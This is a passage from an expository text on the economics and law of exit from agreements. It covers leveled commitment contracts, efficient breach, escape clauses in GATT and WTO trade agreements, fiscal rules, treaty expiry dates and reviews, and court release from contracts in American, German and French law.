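Sandholm and Lesser call these agreements leveled commitment contracts, because the size of the penalty sets the level of commitment. In their model, a customer needs one job done and a supplier has time for one job. The two parties can sign a contract before either knows what other offers it will get. Later, each privately learns its best outside offer and decides whether to leave the contract.

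In one example, the customer's outside price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the supplier's outside pay anywhere between 0 and 110. The customer therefore expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier expects to earn 55, so no rigid contract can satisfy both.

Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5 and let the customer leave for 30 and the supplier for 20. The supplier has to decide first. If it stays, the customer leaves whenever it has found a price below 22.5, which happens 22.5 percent of the time. A supplier that was sure the customer would stay would leave for any offer above 72.5. But if the customer leaves, the supplier is free without paying anything and collects 30 as well. The supplier therefore waits unless its outside offer is above

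52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30)/(1 − 0.225) ≈ 87

Even so, the customer pays about 45.8 on average instead of 50, and the supplier earns about 61.7 instead of 55. Each can fall back on the contract if the outside offers are poor, and can still accept a very good one.

When the customer and supplier must decide at the same time, each may wait for the other to leave. Suppose the penalty for leaving is 26.25 for the customer and 30 for the supplier, and both pay if both leave. In equilibrium, the customer leaves only for a price below about 20.5, and the supplier only for an offer above about 90.2. If the customer finds a price of 22 and the supplier an offer of 85, either would gain by leaving alone. The customer would pay 48.25 in total instead of the contract price of 52.5, and the supplier would keep 55 instead of 52.5. But each stays because the other might leave and pay the penalty. Together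 they lose 85 − 22 = 63 by keeping the contract. On average, both still do better than they would without a contract.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that an exit price can improve on almost any rigid contract. Suppose a rigid contract pays a supplier 50, and the supplier could expect to earn 40 elsewhere. The parties can raise the price to 51 and let the customer leave by paying 11. If the customer leaves, the supplier receives 11 plus an expected 40 elsewhere, so it expects 51 either way. The customer pays 1 more if it stays, but it leaves whenever it finds a price below 40. If there is any real chance of finding such a price, a small enough increase in the contract price leaves both better off on average.

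This argument assumes that the supplier can find other work after the customer leaves. An exit price may not help if the supplier had to turn down that other work to sign the contract and has little to fall back on.

### Misjudging the odds of exit

Each party still has to judge how often the other will use the exit. Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which a supplier turns down a guaranteed 55 to sign a contract for 60, and has no other offer if the customer leaves. The customer can leave by paying a penalty of 10. The supplier believes that outside prices range from 50 to 150, so it expects the customer never to leave. They actually range from 0 to 100, and the customer leaves half the time. The supplier averages (60 + 10)/2 = 35. No combination of price and penalties could have made this deal good for both parties.

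Here the supplier's mistake hurts only the supplier, because only the customer's prospects are uncertain. When both sides' prospects are uncertain, one side's mistake can also hurt the other. For example, a supplier that overestimates the customer's chance of leaving will wait too long to leave itself, and the customer will collect fewer penalties than it expected.

Most of the early applications were in automated trading. Mitsubishi used leveled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. Trading programs can get stuck in a loop, repeatedly leaving a contract and signing an equivalent one. To discourage this, Sandholm and Lesser recommend exit penalties that rise over time.

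In *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, Nguyen and Jennings built a buying program that bargains with several sellers at once. In their earlier design, a provisional deal bound the seller but not the buyer. In the new one, either can leave for a fee, set as a percentage of what the deal is worth to the buyer. The percentage rises towards the deadline because a late exit leaves little time to find a replacement. Suppose the buyer makes a deal worth 58 at time 6, the deadline is at time 10, and the fee rises from 5 to 10 percent over that period. At time 9, leaving costs 8.75 percent of 58, or about 5.1, so the buyer switches only to a deal worth more than 63.1. The program also compares each offer with its forecast of what the other sellers will propose next. Nguyen and Jennings chose percentage fees because programs had gained more with them than with fixed fees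 in earlier tests.

### Efficient breach

Contract law often has a similar effect even when a contract names no exit price. In many cases, a court will make a party that breaks a contract pay "expectation damages" instead of forcing it to perform. These damages put the other party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been kept. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, explains the economic argument that this rule gives people a reason to perform when, and only when, performance increases overall welfare.

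In the opening example, the buyer loses 40 if the seller leaves. If the seller has to pay 40 to leave, it does so only for an outside order worth more than 60, the total value of the original contract. With a penalty of 50, the seller would refuse an order worth 65, although filling it would create more value than the original contract. Damages of 40 give the buyer no share of the gain from a better order, but it can ask for a lower price instead.

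Steven Shavell of Harvard University describes damages as a substitute for detailed terms. A party that must pay for the other's loss if it breaks the contract will keep it in roughly the cases where a more detailed contract would have required it to. The parties don't have to work out those cases in advance, but a court has to measure the loss afterwards.

Full compensation can also lead the victim of a breach to spend too much beforehand. Suppose the buyer can spend 18 on advertising that makes the seller's goods worth 20 more, but is wasted if the goods never arrive. The seller delivers 80 percent of the time, so the advertising brings in only 16 on average, less than it costs. But if damages cover the buyer's whole loss, the buyer gets the extra 20 either way and buys the advertising. Economists call this over-reliance. Kim, Kim and Kim trace the idea to a 1936 article by Fuller and Perdue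 and a formal proof by Shavell in 1980. The remedy they describe is to fix damages at the loss a buyer would suffer after spending the right amount. A decommitment penalty can do the same, because a buyer who will receive 40 or 50 regardless of what it has spent has no reason to overspend.

A different objection is that someone who makes a promise owes the other party performance, not just a choice between performing and paying. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes denied this for contracts, writing that the duty to keep one means only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Brooks (2006), in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, calls Holmes's view the option theory of contract and notes that many scholars think it is a mistaken account of promising.

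The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2007 that contract law departs from the morality of promising by making damages, rather than performance, the normal remedy. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply to her article, accepts much of her account but rejects this claim. Shiffrin (2012) later explained that she objects to the reasons people give for the rule. She would oppose the rule itself in some circumstances if nobody could find a better reason for it than efficiency.

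This objection is much weaker against an exit price that both parties agreed to. A seller who promises to deliver or pay 50, and then pays 50, has kept the promise. The objection is stronger when the buyer was promised delivery and a court later decides that payment is enough.

### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Because governments cannot foresee how hard their industries will press for protection, most trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a government suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask what a government should have to give up to use one.

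In one model of a trade agreement, two governments face a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both gain from low tariffs, but each is tempted to protect its own industry, and the temptation varies unpredictably from one period to the next. Without an escape clause, any violation ends cooperation for good. An escape clause lets a government pay a price, protect its industry for one period and then return to the agreement.

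The results depend on how this price compares with the value of staying in the agreement. Suppose a government values its future cooperation at 10, and would gain 2 from protection in an ordinary year, 6 in a bad year, and 15 in a crisis. (In the full model, the value of future cooperation also depends on the price.)

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Bad year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
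| **4** | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
| **8** | Complies | Complies | Escapes |
| **12** | Complies | Complies | Abandons the agreement |

If the price of using an escape clause is too low, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little. If the price is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe crisis ends the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner prove that there is always some price at which an agreement with the clause does at least as well as one without it. A government that wants to remain in the agreement will pay voluntarily, so an international body only has to confirm the payment, not collect it.

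They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. An escape clause makes the terms less final, so less depends on the first negotiation. However, the model covers only two identical countries, so it cannot show how they would agree on the price of using the clause if one were more vulnerable to lobbying than the other.

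### What governments did with the clauses

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, had an escape clause in Article XIX. A government that used it owed its trading partners compensation, and they could retaliate if it didn't provide it. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used anti-dumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. They also pressed exporting countries to limit their own sales "voluntarily", which raised prices and so compensated the exporters indirectly.

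Rosendorff and Milner see this as evidence that a higher price leads to less use. The comparison is imperfect because Article XIX also required the strictest proof that imports had harmed an industry. In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments banned voluntary export limits and suspended for three years the right to retaliate against some uses of the escape clause. Yet *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown 2002) reports that governments still avoided the clause after its price had fallen. Lowering the price may make little difference while a cheaper substitute is available.

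*Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger, 2009) reports an argument by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc that governments increasingly have to show that their circumstances justify using the escape clause, instead of paying to use it. Pelc attributes this change to the growing ability of trade tribunals to check such claims.

A required wait can also replace compensation. Under WTO rules, a government that has used the escape clause to protect an industry must wait as long as that protection lasted before protecting the industry again. A government that uses the clause in a mildly bad year therefore cannot use it if a worse year follows. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger show that such a limit can raise the expected welfare of governments that have private information about the pressure they face.

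The option to pay can increase the pressure for protection. *When do international economic agreements allow countries to pay to breach?* (Pelc and Urpelainen, 2015) points out that an industry has more reason to lobby if its government can buy its way out of an obligation, because the industry gets the protection while the government pays for it. Their model predicts that trade agreements should avoid such exits, while investment agreements, where the government itself usually gains from a violation, should allow them. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) likewise argues that exceptions affect which groups join forces, and so should not be treated as a safety valve for pressure that already exists. An industry that wants protection may ally itself with environmental or public health campaigners to qualify for an exception.

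### Damages or strict performance

Lawyers distinguish between liability rules, which let others override a right if they pay damages, and property rules, which require the holder's consent. A decommitment penalty is a kind of liability rule, while a party that can leave only by renegotiating faces a property rule.

Maggi and Staiger ask which is better for trade agreements. In their model, an importing government gains from protecting an industry and an exporting government loses, so protection is efficient only if the gain exceeds the loss. But governments rarely compensate each other in cash. The injured country usually raises its own tariffs instead, which hurts the other country more than it helps the injured one.

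Suppose the exporter would lose 10 from protection, and each unit of compensation costs the importer 1.5. The importer would gain one of two equally likely amounts from protection, and no court can verify which. The table shows the governments' average combined gain, compared with free trade, if they cannot renegotiate.

| | Importer gains 9 or 12 | Importer gains 3 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Importer may protect freely** | 0.5 | 6.5 |
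| **Importer may never protect** | 0 | 0 |
| **Damages just high enough to deter protection for the smaller gain** | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| **Damages of 10, the exporter's full loss** | 0 | 7.5 |

When the importer's gain is always close to the exporter's loss, choosing the wrong policy does little harm, and avoiding wasteful payments matters more. The best rule is then a property rule, which here lets the importer decide. When the gain varies widely, damages are worth the waste they cause because they prevent protection that would do great harm. But they should be only 2, much less than the exporter's loss, because each extra unit of damages wastes another half a unit whenever the importer pays. In this example, renegotiation narrows the differences between the rules but doesn't change which ones are best.

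Maggi and Staiger prove that the best damages in their main model are always below the exporter's loss, even if everyone knows the exact size of that loss. This contradicts the standard argument for efficient breach, which assumes that making a payment has no cost beyond the amount paid. It is also a reply to critics who complain that WTO remedies don't fully compensate the victim.

Earlier work in law and economics found that liability rules are better when bargaining is difficult, because nobody has to negotiate before overriding a right. In Maggi and Staiger's model, property rules are better when payments are costly, because damages lead to more payments. Property rules are also better when courts are better informed, because a court that can tell whether protection is justified can permit or forbid it. This could explain a move from damages towards strict performance as the GATT became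 the WTO, though legal scholars disagree about whether such a move took place. Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, traces the main features of the WTO's remedies to the GATT's staff in the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that governments did not design the whole system to suit changing conditions.

Damages affect negotiations even when nobody pays them. About two thirds of WTO disputes end before a final ruling, but the parties negotiate knowing what a ruling would probably cost them.

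### When penalties are limited

Governments keep to their own fiscal limits only about half the time, and breaking them often brings a penalty that benefits nobody. Investors may charge the government more to borrow, or the breach may encourage the next government to ignore the rule, as happened in Chile after 2009. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies rules whose penalties are limited in size and hurt society as well as the government.

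As in the earlier models of fiscal rules, the government wants to spend too much, and only it knows how badly it needs the money. Halac and Yared prove that the best rule imposes either no penalty or the largest one available for that level of borrowing. It is never best to charge a little for a small excess and more for a large one. Intermediate penalties do influence spending, but they also harm society, and the harm outweighs the benefit of the extra discipline.

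For many common patterns of shocks, the best rule is a simple deficit limit with the maximum penalty for exceeding it. If that penalty is severe enough, the government always complies. If it is weak, society must choose between a loose limit that the government will respect even in a crisis and a tighter one that it will sometimes break. The looser limit is better unless crises are rare, in which case the tighter one restrains spending in most years and society seldom bears the penalty.

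The low rate of compliance alone therefore does not show whether existing fiscal rules have failed or are well designed, since even the best available rule may involve some violations. Halac and Yared conclude that a country should tighten its deficit limit when it strengthens its penalties and loosen the limit when it expects greater needs.

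## Expiry dates, reviews and release by a court

A party can leave an agreement at any time by paying an agreed exit price, or without paying once an agreed expiry date arrives. If the parties have set neither, a court may still release one of them after circumstances change.

### Why lasting deals are harder to reach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. States that expect to cooperate for a long time have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more to gain by holding out for better terms.

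Suppose two countries, A and B, can choose between two trade deals. One gives A 55 a year and B 45, and the other does the reverse. Each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before. A country that holds out for a year loses the 45 it could have had by accepting the worse deal. If the other country then gives in, the country that held out gets an extra 10 in every remaining year.

| When the deal ends | Cost of holding out for a year | Value of winning the better deal after a year |
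|---|---|---|
| **After year 2** | 45 | 9 |
| **After year 5** | 45 | 31 |
| **Never** | 45 | 90 |

If the deal is permanent, holding out is worthwhile when the other country is more likely than not to give in. If the deal ends after year 5, a country would lose more from a year's delay than it could gain, even if the other country were certain to give in.

But expiry dates weaken enforcement. Suppose B has accepted 45 a year and could gain 100 by cheating now, which would end all cooperation. Under a permanent deal, B would lose future benefits worth 405, so it would keep its word. If the deal had only two more years to run, B would lose 77, so it would cheat.

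In Fearon's model, each side waits for the other to give in. If neither does so at once, the average delay is

difference between the deals ÷ (discount rate × combined gain from the deals each side likes less)

In the example, the average delay is 10/(0.1 × 90), or about 1.1 years. If the countries care more about the future and the discount rate is only 5 percent, it doubles.

Fearon finds this kind of standoff in world trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to run out. In talks over the following decades, governments argued more about who should make concessions than about cheating. Fearon warns that this does not prove bargaining is a bigger obstacle than enforcement, because governments rarely begin serious talks about a deal they could not enforce.

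The model allows only two possible deals. If the countries could propose any compromise and knew each other's costs, they would usually agree immediately. If each country's costs are private, they can still delay, because holding out shows that a country can manage without a deal. In a random sample of international agreements, those without an expiry date took about twice as long to negotiate as those with one. This fits the theory, although governments may also choose permanent terms for subjects that are harder to settle.

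### Expiry dates as a chance to learn

An expiry date also helps when the parties don't know how an agreement will work. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) gives the example of two states that invest equally in a research venture. They expect a total profit of $25 billion and want to share it equally, but they can't predict whose industries will benefit more from the new technology. If they sign a short-term agreement, they can see who gained more and adjust their investments in the next one.

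In her model, states dislike risk and renegotiation is costly, so a short agreement is worthwhile only if the division of the gains is uncertain enough and the states can learn from experience. If the first state's economy grows by an unexpected $50 billion, some of the growth may come from the venture and some from a good harvest. The more the economy fluctuates for other reasons, the longer the states have to wait before they can learn much from a review. If they can learn very little, they do better to sign one long agreement and save the cost of new talks.

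Koremenos assumes that each new agreement restores the division the states originally intended. That assumption is reasonable if their bargaining power stays the same, but a state that gains more than expected may become strong enough to keep its advantage. An expiry date would be useless to the small group that gave up its chance to attack in return for a promise of 60 units, because the large group could offer it 20 once the promise expired.

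States often put expiry dates in their agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, most of which have a limited term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. States choose these limits deliberately, since a treaty that doesn't mention its duration normally continues indefinitely. International law even presumes that states may not withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause, as the book's first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, points out.

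About 60 percent of the agreements in the sample dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and Koremenos finds that these agreements were more likely to have a limited term. One team judged how uncertain the conditions were and a separate team recorded the terms, so neither judgment could influence the other. The pattern supports her account of why states choose expiry dates, but it does not show that expiry dates made the agreements work better, because states did not choose their terms at random.

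The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep coffee prices up, shows how a limited term can make a deal possible. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow quickly and wanted room to do so. They could all accept quotas that would soon expire. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. The arrangement also let members leave without breaking their word, as the United States eventually did.

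### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. They argued that a known end date would encourage other states to prepare weapons in time for it.

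Many states without nuclear weapons objected because they could not tell how much the treaty would disadvantage them. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind, and Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe. The Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that chose to leave. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and West Germany wanted a term of only five to ten years. The final treaty ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its members would vote on whether to extend it.

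Members also met every five years to review the treaty. In 1980 they could not agree on a final statement because they were too divided over disarmament and access to technology. By 1995, many of the early uncertainties had disappeared. Nearly every state had joined, trade in civilian nuclear technology was flourishing, and inspections had not held back the members' industries. The members then extended the treaty indefinitely.

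Koremenos presents this as a case of states learning how an agreement works before making it permanent. Onderco adds that the United States had given its allies military aid and security guarantees, and that attitudes to nuclear weapons had changed, especially in West Germany. So some of the members' original fears faded because their circumstances improved, rather than because they had learned more about the treaty.

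Critics in 1995 said that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and some proposed a series of shorter extensions to keep up the pressure. Once the treaty was permanent, countries could no longer threaten not to renew it, though Canada argued that permanence would also hold the nuclear powers to their disarmament promise indefinitely.

### Investment before an expiry date

An approaching expiry date can discourage investment. Suppose a country can build a wind farm for 30 and save 8 a year for five years under a fixed limit on its emissions. The savings total 40, so it builds. But if the limit expires after two years, the other countries will demand a lower one in the new talks, because the wind farm makes it cheap for this country to cut emissions. If this costs the country half of its savings in the last three years, it saves only 16 + 12 = 28, so it doesn't build.

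This is the hold-up problem applied to climate policy. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) shows that a short agreement can reduce investment so much that every country would be better off with no agreement. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that countries also invest less because they expect the talks to limit the damage from emissions anyway. The danger is greatest when many countries take part and the technology is expensive and long-lasting.

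A permanent limit would protect investment, but nobody knows how much the world should emit several decades from now. The best length therefore depends on the degree of uncertainty and how badly new talks would disrupt investment. In one version of Harstad's model, an expiry date is worthwhile only if the variance of unexpected changes in greenhouse gases exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises with the square of the technology's cost, so doubling the cost quadruples the threshold.

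Harstad also finds that a shorter agreement should set stricter limits, to make up for the weaker incentive to invest. If an important country has stayed out, the others may prefer a short agreement so that they can soon negotiate again with more members.

Countries can avoid much of this trade-off by scheduling a review but keeping the old limits in force if the talks fail. A country with a wind farm can easily meet those limits, so the others cannot take its savings by threatening to have no agreement. Harstad suggests setting these limits very low and then agreeing to relax them after countries have invested. In his model, this procedure can produce the ideal levels of both investment and emissions, even though the countries would seem to be breaking their promises each time.

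The disadvantage is that any country that benefits from the old limits can block a change. An expiry date gives more power to countries that want new terms, while a review gives more power to those that prefer the existing ones. Harstad's results also assume that countries keep to the limits they agree on. This is hard to test because, by his count, there have been only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

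### Release from a treaty

Reviews and expiry dates do not help if a surprise comes long before the scheduled date. When many states face repeated shocks, they may let an organisation such as the International Monetary Fund adjust the terms for them. Otherwise, a state that wants to leave may have to rely on the general law of treaties.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach, or use the rule to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. The boundary exception protects weak states, which need a fixed boundary most when a neighbour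 has grown stronger.

The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in 1992. It argued that communism had ended, the project had become less profitable, and people knew more about the environmental damage it could do.

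The court rejected the argument. It found that the political system had not been an essential basis of the agreement and that lower profits had not radically transformed the two countries' obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already allowed the parties to take it into account. The court held that the treaty was still in force and told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's role, to negotiate how to carry it out. A clause that allows for adjustment can therefore make release less likely, because it shows that the parties expected some change.

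### When a price index fails

American courts usually hold companies to a bad bargain, but one judge made an exception in *Aluminum Company of America v. Essex Group* (1980). In 1967, ALCOA agreed to turn Essex's alumina into aluminium for many years. The price depended partly on an index of wholesale industrial prices, which the companies chose because it had followed ALCOA's costs well in the past. Making aluminium takes huge amounts of electricity, and after the oil crisis of 1973, the cost of electricity rose much faster than the index. ALCOA stood to lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract.

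The judge decided that both companies had been mistaken in thinking the index was suitable. He could have ended the contract, but Essex would then have lost its long-term supply. Instead, he rewrote the price to give ALCOA a profit of at least one cent per pound, as long as the total stayed below a ceiling in the original contract.

The companies settled while the case was on appeal, so no higher court ruled on the new price. Other American courts have rarely followed the decision. Many scholars object that judges are badly placed to write commercial terms, though some specialists in long-term contracts have defended the decision. In *Northern Indiana Public Service v. Carbon County Coal* (1986), a federal appeals court refused to release an electricity company from a 20-year contract to buy coal after cheaper power became available elsewhere. The court reasoned that a buyer who accepts a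 fixed price also accepts the risk that the market price will fall.

### German and French law

German judges have more power to change a contract. They developed this power after the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, when debts fixed in marks became worthless, and parliament wrote the rule into section 313 of the Civil Code in 2002. A party can demand new terms if the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed seriously, and the parties would not have signed the same contract if they had foreseen the change. Holding the party to the old terms must also be unreasonable, given how the contract divides the risks. If the contract can't be adapted, the party may leave it.

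The German rule also applies when an important shared assumption was wrong from the start. It could therefore help a buyer and seller who both wrongly assumed that no bank could block their sale, even if nothing changed after they signed.

French civil courts long refused to do anything similar. In the Canal de Craponne case of 1876, France's highest civil court refused to raise irrigation fees that dated from the sixteenth century, although they no longer came close to covering the cost of maintaining the canal. Since 2016, Article 1195 of the French Civil Code has allowed a party to request renegotiation if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly and the party had not accepted that risk. The party has to keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the two sides can agree either to end the contract or to ask a judge to adapt it. If they can't agree, one side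 alone can ask the judge to revise or end the contract.

Under both systems, the prospect of a judge's decision influences the negotiations. A party that benefits from the old terms cannot simply refuse to talk, as it could in an ordinary renegotiation.

### Whether release weakens promises

The main objection to these rules is that a promise is worth less if a court may later cancel it. A supplier that might be released from a low price is less reliable, and buyers will pay less for its promises. The usual reply is that release does no harm if the parties would have agreed to it beforehand, because the court is then only filling a gap in the contract.

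In the berry contract, the farmer has promised to deliver for $40, and there is a 1 percent chance that a disease will make delivery wasteful. If that happened, a right to release would let him cancel for nothing instead of paying the baker about $50. This saves him about 50 cents a year on average and costs the baker the same amount, so lowering the price to $39.50 would leave both as well off as before. The right therefore makes them better off overall only if suddenly losing $50 would hurt the farmer more than gaining it would help the baker, or if negotiating a cancellation would be slow or expensive.

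The reply is weaker for ALCOA, a large company that could have absorbed the loss. Keeping the old price would mainly have moved money from ALCOA to Essex. But the companies had chosen an index to keep the price close to ALCOA's costs, which suggests they had not meant ALCOA to bear such a large gap between the two. A court would not have this evidence if the contract had simply fixed the price.

The same test would hold the large group to its promise, which the small group needed in case the balance of power shifted. But a court that applies the test has to guess what the parties would have wanted, after one of them has gained a strong reason to misremember. Parties who distrust courts can limit this risk by stating in the contract who bears which losses. French law generally lets them exclude Article 1195. But parties who sign such a clause give up the court's help with events that neither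 has imagined, and they cannot estimate how much that help would have been worth.
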